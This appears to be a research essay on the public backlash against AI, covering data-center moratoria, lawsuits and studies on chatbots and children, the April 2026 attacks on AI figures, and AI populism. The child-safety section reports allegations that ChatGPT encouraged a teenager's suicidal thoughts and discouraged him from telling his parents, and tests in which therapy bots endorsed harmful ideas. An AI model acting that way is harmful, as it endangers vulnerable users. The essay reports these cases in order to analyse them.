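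New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued the first statewide moratorium on July 14. The state stopped issuing only certain environmental permits, for up to a year, while it studies the effects of data centers, and applications it had already judged complete can proceed. A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it gives the state time to gather information and can be reversed. Box Elder County similarly used its 180-day moratorium to write rules it had lacked when O'Leary arrived. None of the harms to residents justifies the death threats against the county's commissioners or the shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman.

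The issue had already affected elections in November 2025, when Georgia voters angry about electricity bills replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates power prices. By the summer of 2026, candidates from both parties were competing to oppose data centers. Alexander describes a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan who backed a one-year moratorium, and the governor of Texas, who ordered data centers to pay their own way and conserve water. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, called his opponent the "number one fan of data centers", while she blamed him for "data centers in our backyards".

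These advertisements show what politicians thought voters wanted in November. The results of such races are weak evidence of voters' views on data centers, because no candidate openly favored the centers. The June primary in Box Elder County was a better test, since Republicans there could choose between commissioners who had approved a data center and challengers from the same party. But turnout was only about 33%, and both winners said voters also wanted change for other reasons.

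## Chatbots and children

The fear that chatbots harm children resembles past technology panics more than any other part of the backlash does, because adults are again worried about what a new medium does to the young. Dubèl and colleagues found no panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands in 2023, but thought one might still come once more children used chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a national survey, found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, an increase of almost half in a year. Most of these users had not told anyone about it.

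### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented personas, such as a film villain, a therapist or a girlfriend. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and by 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. Children and teenagers have always made up a large portion of its users, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026).

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI persona. His mother sued the company that October, accusing it of abusing her son sexually and emotionally. Several other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Florida case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI settled the cases in 2026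 for an undisclosed amount, so no jury decided whether its product had caused the deaths.

Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that Character.AI ended open-ended chats, its main product, for users under 18 by November 25, 2025, and introduced age checks. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but others doubted that the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

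Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, but alarm about children may not have been the only cause. The company said in court filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without its enormous legal costs, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

Character.AI planned to sell its platform together with the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The first bidder offered $10 million through a firm created one day before Character.AI selected it (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). A judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The attorneys general of 41 states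 and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms of the sale, or at least to exclude children's conversations.

The same bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. Under the final terms, the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The attorneys general had also objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, and the announced exclusion doesn't clearly cover those chats if the user has since turned 18.

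### The suits against OpenAI

The main case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. They also argue that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

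OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation.

A San Francisco court now handles the case together with others like it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' description of eight of them. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, so the litigation is only partly about children. Lawyers told the judge in July that about two dozen suits could grow to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs'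 lead lawyers (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state could win on these grounds without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to a single assessment of the evidence, which eight attorneys general endorsed.

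### What individual cases can show

Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide at a rate of roughly 10 per 100,000 a year. Suppose ten million teenagers use chatbots regularly. Even if chatbots had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths in this group would be:

10,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 a year

The fact that a teenager who died had used a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence against the chatbot. The conversations are much better evidence, because a chat log records what the product wrote to a particular child, whereas Wertham had to infer what comic books did to his patients. But the log can't show what the child would have done without the chatbot, and lawyers choose which parts to quote.

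According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 36 cases from news reports found that severe outcomes occurred disproportionately among adolescents. Journalists are more likely to cover the death of a child than that of a middle-aged man, so the finding doesn't show that adolescents are at greater risk.

The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested how ten therapy and companion bots respond to teenagers in distress. He posed as the teenagers and proposed harmful ideas, such as staying alone in a bedroom for a month. The bots endorsed these ideas in 19 of 60 attempts (Clark, 2025, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*). Clark picked the bots for convenience, and companies have since replaced many of the models. But the results show that the failures described in the lawsuits were not confined to one company or a few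 unusual conversations.

### What company figures can show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These numbers do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night. OpenAI also did not publish separate figures for minors.

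The same data can sound trivial if one counts messages, because even a person in crisis sends many ordinary ones. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01% of messages. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this figure with one from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". The estimates differ so much partly because the second is a share of teenagers who used chatbots in a certain way, which may include someone who once joked with a persona out of curiosity.

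Companies could answer many of the open questions with data they already have. Character.AI assigned internal risk scores to users it had flagged, and planned to sell these scores along with other assets. Independent researchers could have used such scores, with names removed, to study whether users got better or worse over time.

### Studies of young users

Experiments that randomly assign people to a chatbot provide the clearest evidence of cause and effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a human stranger, and Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT.

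Other researchers surveyed people who had chosen to use chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied Character.AI users, and Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt (2025) studied Danish high-school students. *I am here for you* (2025) tested which style of chatbot young adolescents prefer.

| Study | Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
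| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | Three weeks of Replika or word games, at random | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| Li and colleagues | About 300 first-year university students | Two weeks of texting a chatbot or another student, or keeping a journal, at random | Texting a student reduced loneliness; the chatbot did no better than the journal |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Four weeks of ChatGPT, with the type of conversation assigned at random | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
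| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 adult users of Character.AI | Survey and chat logs | Use for companionship went with lower well-being |
| Herbener and Damholdt | 1,599 high-school students | Survey | The few who sought support from chatbots were lonelier |
| *I am here for you* | 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, with a parent each | Reading two scripted conversations | Adolescents preferred the friend-like style, especially those with more stress and weaker relationships |

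The experiments provide little evidence that companion chatbots make the average user lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games in Guingrich and Graziano's trial were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But a trial with about 90 people in each group will usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial also lasted only three weeks, while some of the teenagers in the lawsuits used a chatbot for months.

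The surveys look worse for chatbots, but lonely people may seek out AI companions, so the loneliness may have come first. The same problem affects the finding about heavy users in Fang and colleagues' experiment, because participants chose how much to chat. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes that sustained AI companionship lowers well-being by reducing contact with people. Li and colleagues' result makes this more worrying, since it suggests that human contact would have helped more.

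Some users do report benefits. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, a ban could lead to deaths. But the survey had no comparison group, and *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cautions that a chatbot may not be safe even if users believe it helped them. The review calls for studies that follow young users over time, especially those at high risk.

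None of the experiments had minors use a companion chatbot for weeks. That would be hard to justify ethically, so researchers may have to rely on natural experiments. Character.AI's ban was one, since it cut off users just under 18 but not those just over 18. Comparing the two groups before and after November 2025 could show whether losing the chatbot helped or hurt the younger users, if the age checks worked.

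### The dispute over social media

Researchers have argued for years over a similar question about social media. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since about 2012, especially among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the claim of a technology-driven epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science". She argued that most of the evidence was correlational and that young people who are already depressed may use social media more.

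Critics of Haidt's view often cite Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), who analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt objects that such figures combine social media with television, and girls with boys. He also argues that studies of individuals miss harm to whole groups, because a girl who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it may only become more isolated.

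Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could compare entire student bodies with and without it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

Later studies also found small harms. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. Increases in social media use preceded increases in depressive symptoms, but not the reverse, which counts against Odgers's alternative explanation.

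Social media therefore probably does some harm, though much less on average than Haidt's account requires. The average effect can be small even if a minority is severely harmed. If one teenager in a hundred got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would worsen by only 0.03 standard deviations.

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta reached a large settlement with the states. Courts deal with the minority of children who may have been harmed. Harm to one plaintiff is consistent with a small average effect, so a verdict doesn't settle the dispute about averages.

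Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial was too small to justify dismissing concern about chatbots. To detect an effect as small as that of quitting Facebook, a simple trial would need about 8,700 participants, nearly 50 times as many as theirs had.

### Does rare but severe harm justify alarm?

Concern about chatbots and children meets several of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic. Parents are worried and hostile toward the companies, and attorneys general from both parties agree that the threat is serious. The concern has so far not met the criterion of volatility, since it has grown for two years. Character.AI turned out to be nearly as unable to defend itself as the comic book publishers were, but OpenAI is in a stronger position.

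Whether the concern is disproportionate depends on what people fear. Suppose chatbots raise the risk of suicide by 5% among the ten million teenage users in the earlier example. That would mean 50 more deaths a year, but an added risk of only 1 in 200,000 for each user. A mother would be badly mistaken to think that asking ChatGPT about algebra puts her son in mortal danger, but a regulator could reasonably think that 50 deaths a year call for a safer product.

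Comparing the reaction to chatbots with reactions to other products, as Goode recommends, leads to the same conclusion. In 2019 Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million Rock 'n Play infant sleepers after more than 30 babies had died in them over ten years. Few people called the recall a moral panic, although nearly all the babies who slept in one survived. The comparison is imperfect because parents could easily replace the sleeper with a crib, while some teenagers may have no other confidant. That difference is a reason to prefer safer chatbots to a general ban.

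The 5% is an assumption. The effect could be zero, or chatbots could prevent more deaths than they cause. Nobody has the evidence to justify general alarm about all children. But the chat logs and Clark's tests justify fixing known failures, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal child is defective, however rarely it does so.

### Do the laws fit the evidence?

New York and California passed two of the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both require companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. In California, a company that knows a user is a minor must tell the user every three hours to take a break and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them.

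The crisis procedures fit the evidence well, since they address the failure that the lawsuits and tests have documented without affecting harmless conversations. The case for the reminders is weaker. Many people who grow attached to a chatbot know that it is a machine, and a user can become dependent on it in sessions shorter than three hours. *I am here for you* suggests that the chatbot's style matters more to vulnerable adolescents, and a reminder every three hours hardly changes that style. California's extra protections for minors depend on companies knowing which users are minors.

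From July 2027 California will require companies to report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. This is useful because the requirement will produce evidence as well as act on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it could amount to a ban on minors using such products. The veto was defensible because so little is known about the chatbots' average effects, though Character.AI imposed much the same ban on itself two weeks later.

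### Would the charge of panic have delayed safeguards?

In 2023 Grady and Castro advised lawmakers to wait until fear of AI had faded. It had not faded by 2025, so if New York and California had followed that advice, they would have passed neither law.

The companies' own measures mostly followed public pressure. Character.AI announced new protections for minors in the week of the Florida suit. OpenAI described planned improvements to its safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls a month later. The companies may already have been working on these measures, but the timing suggests that the lawsuits at least sped them up. Calling the parents' complaints a panic would not have stopped them from suing, but it could have made legislators and journalists less willing to listen. In 2023, for example, Grady and Castro dismissed a report of a chatbot-related suicide because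 it resembled old scares about novels.

Acting in haste also has risks. Before Character.AI's ban took effect, a Berkeley bioethics professor warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that suddenly losing their chatbots could put some young users at risk of self-harm. The company did phase in the ban, first limiting how many hours a day minors could chat. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, add that a chatbot which only refuses to talk and recites a crisis number may protect its maker from liability while failing the teenager. They want general-purpose chatbots to guide young people toward treatments that work. Companies could test such designs against the usual refusals. Both groups would get some help, unlike in an experiment that exposes children to a possible harm.

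## Anger at AI companies and their owners

Unlike parents who sue a chatbot company over what its product did, some people are angry about who owns AI and who makes the decisions about it, and a safer product would not satisfy them. In April 2026, this anger seemed to turn violent.

### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood. The gunfire woke Gibson and his 8-year-old son, but neither was hurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the shooter left a note on the doorstep reading "NO DATA CENTERS". According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), local opposition to data centers had been widespread but never violent. The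 local broadcaster WFYI (2026) reported that the police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident and that the FBI joined the investigation. The note shows what the shooter opposed, but the reason could have been electricity bills, dislike of AI or hatred of the companies.

Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses in San Francisco that belong to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 a.m., a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to guards, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying a three-part document. According to *Criminal Complaint* (2026), by the FBI agent Villalobos, the document listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and one part concerned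 "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama had also joined an online forum of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and had written that AI executives were "gambling with your future" and "almost nothing like you". These writings combine fear of extinction with resentment of elites. His lawyer said he had a history of autism and mental illness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, and later said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. If so, his writings may not explain why he became violent, though they show what preoccupied him.

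In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. He also faces two federal charges, which carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). It also quotes the chief prosecutor's promise to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They suspected she might be an accomplice, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026), though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San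 Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Altman and Gibson were probably each attacked once in April 2026, although many commentators counted a second attack on Altman, on April 12. Police said shots from a car had struck his home that day, but Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, noted that it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at it deliberately. The two people arrested faced charges of negligent discharge of a weapon, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

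We can't learn much about the public from either. In Navigator's September poll, 29% of Americans, or nearly 80 million adults, had a very unfavorable view of AI. Even if ten of them had attacked someone, that would be one in eight million.

### Sun's account of AI populism

Jasmine Sun wrote about the attacks in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), a day after the April 12 gunfire, which she took to be the second attack. She defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public to lay off workers and watch the population. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether self-driving taxis are safer, because they object to the social change AI represents.

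Sun admits that she doesn't know what motivated the attackers, but she presents the attack on Altman, local campaigns against data centers and efforts to expose artists who use AI as forms of the same populism. That grouping is too broad, because a rancher can oppose a data center for fear that it will dry up his spring without having any opinion about billionaires, and an illustrator who denounces a colleague for using AI is attacking someone no richer than herself.

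Sun's reporting from inside the industry better supports the idea that people have grounds for resentment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she described asking researchers at leading AI companies what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, and that few jobs might be left. Some people she knew had joined these companies partly to own shares before their labor lost its value. Sun interviewed friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, all off the record, so nobody can check how typical they were. If they were, many people building AI expect the public to suffer from it and are protecting themselves.

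The interviews don't support AI populism's claim that the people building AI have sinister aims. The most common justification Sun heard was that AI would cure diseases and make goods cheap. Others said that somebody would build it anyway. Neither attitude is a plot against workers, though a critic could fairly call either one reckless.

### Populism or ordinary distrust?

Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, doubts that most people have formed a new worldview about AI. In a reply to Sun, quoted by precariatmusings in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, he says people see AI as "an extension of an already inequitable system", which would make "AI populism" just populism. The same piece adds that elites in English-speaking countries have kept most of the gains from economic change since about 1980, so few people now believe a promise to share the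 gains from AI.

Sun's account implies that people will oppose AI even when it benefits them, whereas Merchant's implies that they will judge it largely by whether they trust the people in charge, and that a change of owner or government would change their minds.

Sun's description fits a minority. Eriksson and colleagues found that risks and benefits largely account for how acceptable uses of AI seem, so most people do care whether it is useful. The committed moral opponents in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* fit Sun's description better, although many of them may object to the technology rather than its owners. Boudreau reports that 55% of Americans use AI at least weekly and 51% view it unfavorably, so at least 6% must do both. The share may be much larger, but people can use AI and dislike it for many reasons besides populism.

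Most people also don't rank AI high among their political concerns. Sun wrote that it was gaining importance faster than any other issue among American voters. In Navigator's polls, the share who named it as a priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 16% in September, but 60% named inflation and the cost of living. If people had a worldview that organized their politics around resisting AI, they should have ranked it higher.

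### Does distrust predict opposition better than income?

In Pew's August 2024 survey, 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. AI experts were nearly as distrustful of the companies, at 55%, so the distrust doesn't come only from ignorance of the industry. Many Americans trust neither party to handle AI and data centers, according to Boudreau.

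Income is a poor predictor of who opposes AI, and it made almost no difference to opposition to local data centers. Gender mattered far more in Navigator's September poll. Boudreau reports that among people under 55, 58% of men but only 36% of women viewed AI favorably. Neither income nor resentment of billionaires obviously explains this 22-point gap, since many men and women share a household.

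*The Violent AI Backlash* (IntelligentHQ, 2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 feared that AI would replace jobs their families depend on. This is weak evidence of a class divide, because 53% of all Americans expressed a similar fear in the Reuters and Ipsos poll. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in the same article, thinks many people doubt they will be among the winners because of what technology has done over the last 20 years. His explanation is about trust and could apply to people at any income.

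If people resent elites, their anger should rise when executives they dislike gain political favor. The change of president in January 2025 provides a rough test. In 2021, under Joe Biden, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, under Donald Trump, the figures were 50% and 51%. Control of the White House had changed parties without a matching reversal in Democrats' and Republicans' incomes, and the heads of several large technology companies had attended Trump's inauguration. Anger among Democrats apparently did rise, though part of the increase in their concern probably came earlier, with the general jump in 2023.

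Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 17,193 people in 17 countries to test more directly what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor was confidence in the institutions behind AI and in the rules and safeguards around it, ahead of expected benefits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because trusting AI and trusting the people who run it are nearly the same attitude. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who come to dislike AI are likely to think worse of the companies that make it.

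Distrust probably predicts opposition to AI better than income does, mainly because income predicts it so badly. To measure the difference, researchers would need to ask people how much they trust business and government in general before mentioning AI, then see whether trust or income better predicts their votes on a data center or an AI law.

### Countries with more trust

If distrust of those in charge causes opposition to AI, we would expect less concern about AI in countries where more people trust their government. In the 25-country Pew survey by Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 89% of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the largest share in the survey, and only about a fifth were mainly concerned about AI. In the United States, 44% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, and half were mainly concerned. But Greece had the lowest trust, at 22%,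 and slightly less concern than the United States.

precariatmusings compares America with China and argues that the Chinese are relaxed about AI because their leaders have raised living standards enormously since 1979. The newsletter offers no survey data, but the public relations firm Edelman found in late 2025 that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The explanation is plausible, though people in an authoritarian country may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

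The newsletter is wrong that hostility to AI is peculiar to English-speaking countries. In the Pew survey, Italians, Brazilians and Greeks were about as concerned as Americans. Its view that Scandinavian elites have kept sharing the gains of growth is more plausible, since it fits the low fear of replacement that Jacobs found in Denmark. But generous support for people between jobs could explain that low fear without any special trust in elites.

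### Can billionaires be folk devils?

Cohen thought a successful moral panic needs a folk devil with little power, such as the Mods and Rockers, whom the British police and courts treated harshly. AI executives, by contrast, can hire lawyers and lobbyists, and journalists report almost everything they say. After the attack on Altman, whom many people blame, the police and courts in San Francisco protected him, and an FBI official promised that the bureau would not tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders".

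Sociologists have since loosened the requirement that folk devils be unable to answer their accusers. Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued in 1995 that folk devils had begun to fight back, because more media outlets and pressure groups were now willing to defend them. Their examples were young people and single mothers, who gained some protection from these defenders but little power. The concept was useful for showing how a society can direct its anxiety at people who are in no position to answer, and it loses much of that use when applied to some of the richest people in the world.

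Rich people can still attract exaggerated hatred. In March 2009 vandals smashed windows at the Edinburgh home of Fred Goodwin, who had run the Royal Bank of Scotland until the government had to rescue it. Newspapers made Goodwin the face of a financial crisis that thousands of people had helped cause, but the bank had failed under his leadership and taxpayers had paid for it.

Some anger at AI executives resembles the treatment of a folk devil, because it doesn't distinguish one executive from another. Sun notes that many opponents group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech", although the two companies take different positions on policy. Calling executives "sociopaths", as Moreno-Gama did, diagnoses them instead of criticizing their decisions. But the executives did make those decisions, and unlike the Mods, they supplied many of the most alarming statements themselves, including warnings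 that their work might destroy civilization. One of Senator Bernie Sanders's popular videos against AI consists largely of clips of AI executives talking.

The idea of the folk devil therefore describes how some people talk about AI executives, but it does not explain well why those people are angry. An accusation against an executive is disproportionate if it goes beyond what he has said or done, which is easy to check because these executives speak in public so often.

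### Who led whom?

Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe three ways a panic can start. In the grassroots model, ordinary people are already worried, and politicians and journalists express that worry. In the elite-engineered model, powerful people create alarm to distract the public from other problems. In the interest-group model, organizations such as unions, churches or professional associations promote an issue because it helps their cause.

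The American backlash began at the grassroots. Concern about AI jumped in polls in 2023, while most politicians were still saying little about it. Sun attended closed-door meetings in Washington in February 2026 and heard that policymakers were too paralyzed to act. When she returned in late March, policymakers, unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were all hurrying to write AI plans in response to anger that already existed.

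The interest-group model fits better after they arrived. Sun thinks the uncertainty about AI lets people use it to justify whatever policy they already wanted, and her main example is Sanders. He introduced a bill for a 32-hour working week in March 2024, and had called for universal public health insurance and higher taxes on billionaires long before ChatGPT. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of his Senate committee recommended the shorter week as a response to AI, along with a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

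A shorter working week is an old proposal, but it could still be a good way to share the gain if AI lets people do the same work in less time. The evidence that Sanders's staff presented was much weaker than this argument. They warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, more than half of the total, within ten years. They got this number by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work could be automated. The panic theory predicts this kind of exaggeration, and it came from a politician's office after public concern had already risen.

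In December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. He was following communities that had already organized against them, but pollsters disagreed at the time about whether most voters opposed having one nearby. He may have been ahead of many voters, and publicity for his proposal could have helped opposition spread.

Republican opinion is better evidence that leaders did not create the hostility. Trump has defended data centers and called the fear of AI a hoax, but Boudreau found that 53% of Republicans viewed data centers unfavorably, as did half of those who identify with Trump's movement. Some Republican politicians have gone along with their voters. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Unlike a moratorium, this would produce the evidence on layoffs that both sides lack.

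### The industry's money

Sun wrote on jasmi.news that her February visit to Washington convinced her that the industry's side had the money, while its opponents had public support. She was almost right about the money. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta set up its own political committees. But some of the industry's money supports the other side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

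This spending confirms part of what populists believe, since a few very rich people are trying to choose the lawmakers who will regulate them. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. The committee's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, and not for wanting to regulate AI. This choice suggests that the industry's strategists doubted voters would side with AI companies.

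OpenAI has also tried concessions. In a policy paper published in the spring of 2026, it floated higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour week, and criticized the concentration of wealth in firms like itself, according to jasmi.news. Sun thinks only a "grand bargain" that redistributes the gains from AI can resolve the conflict peacefully. If distrust is the main problem, the paper will do little, because people who don't trust OpenAI have no reason to believe its promises. A law that taxed AI profits and distributed the money would not depend on that trust. It would also be a good test of the resentment explanation, because some opponents would have a share of the profits while the same billionaires still made the decisions.
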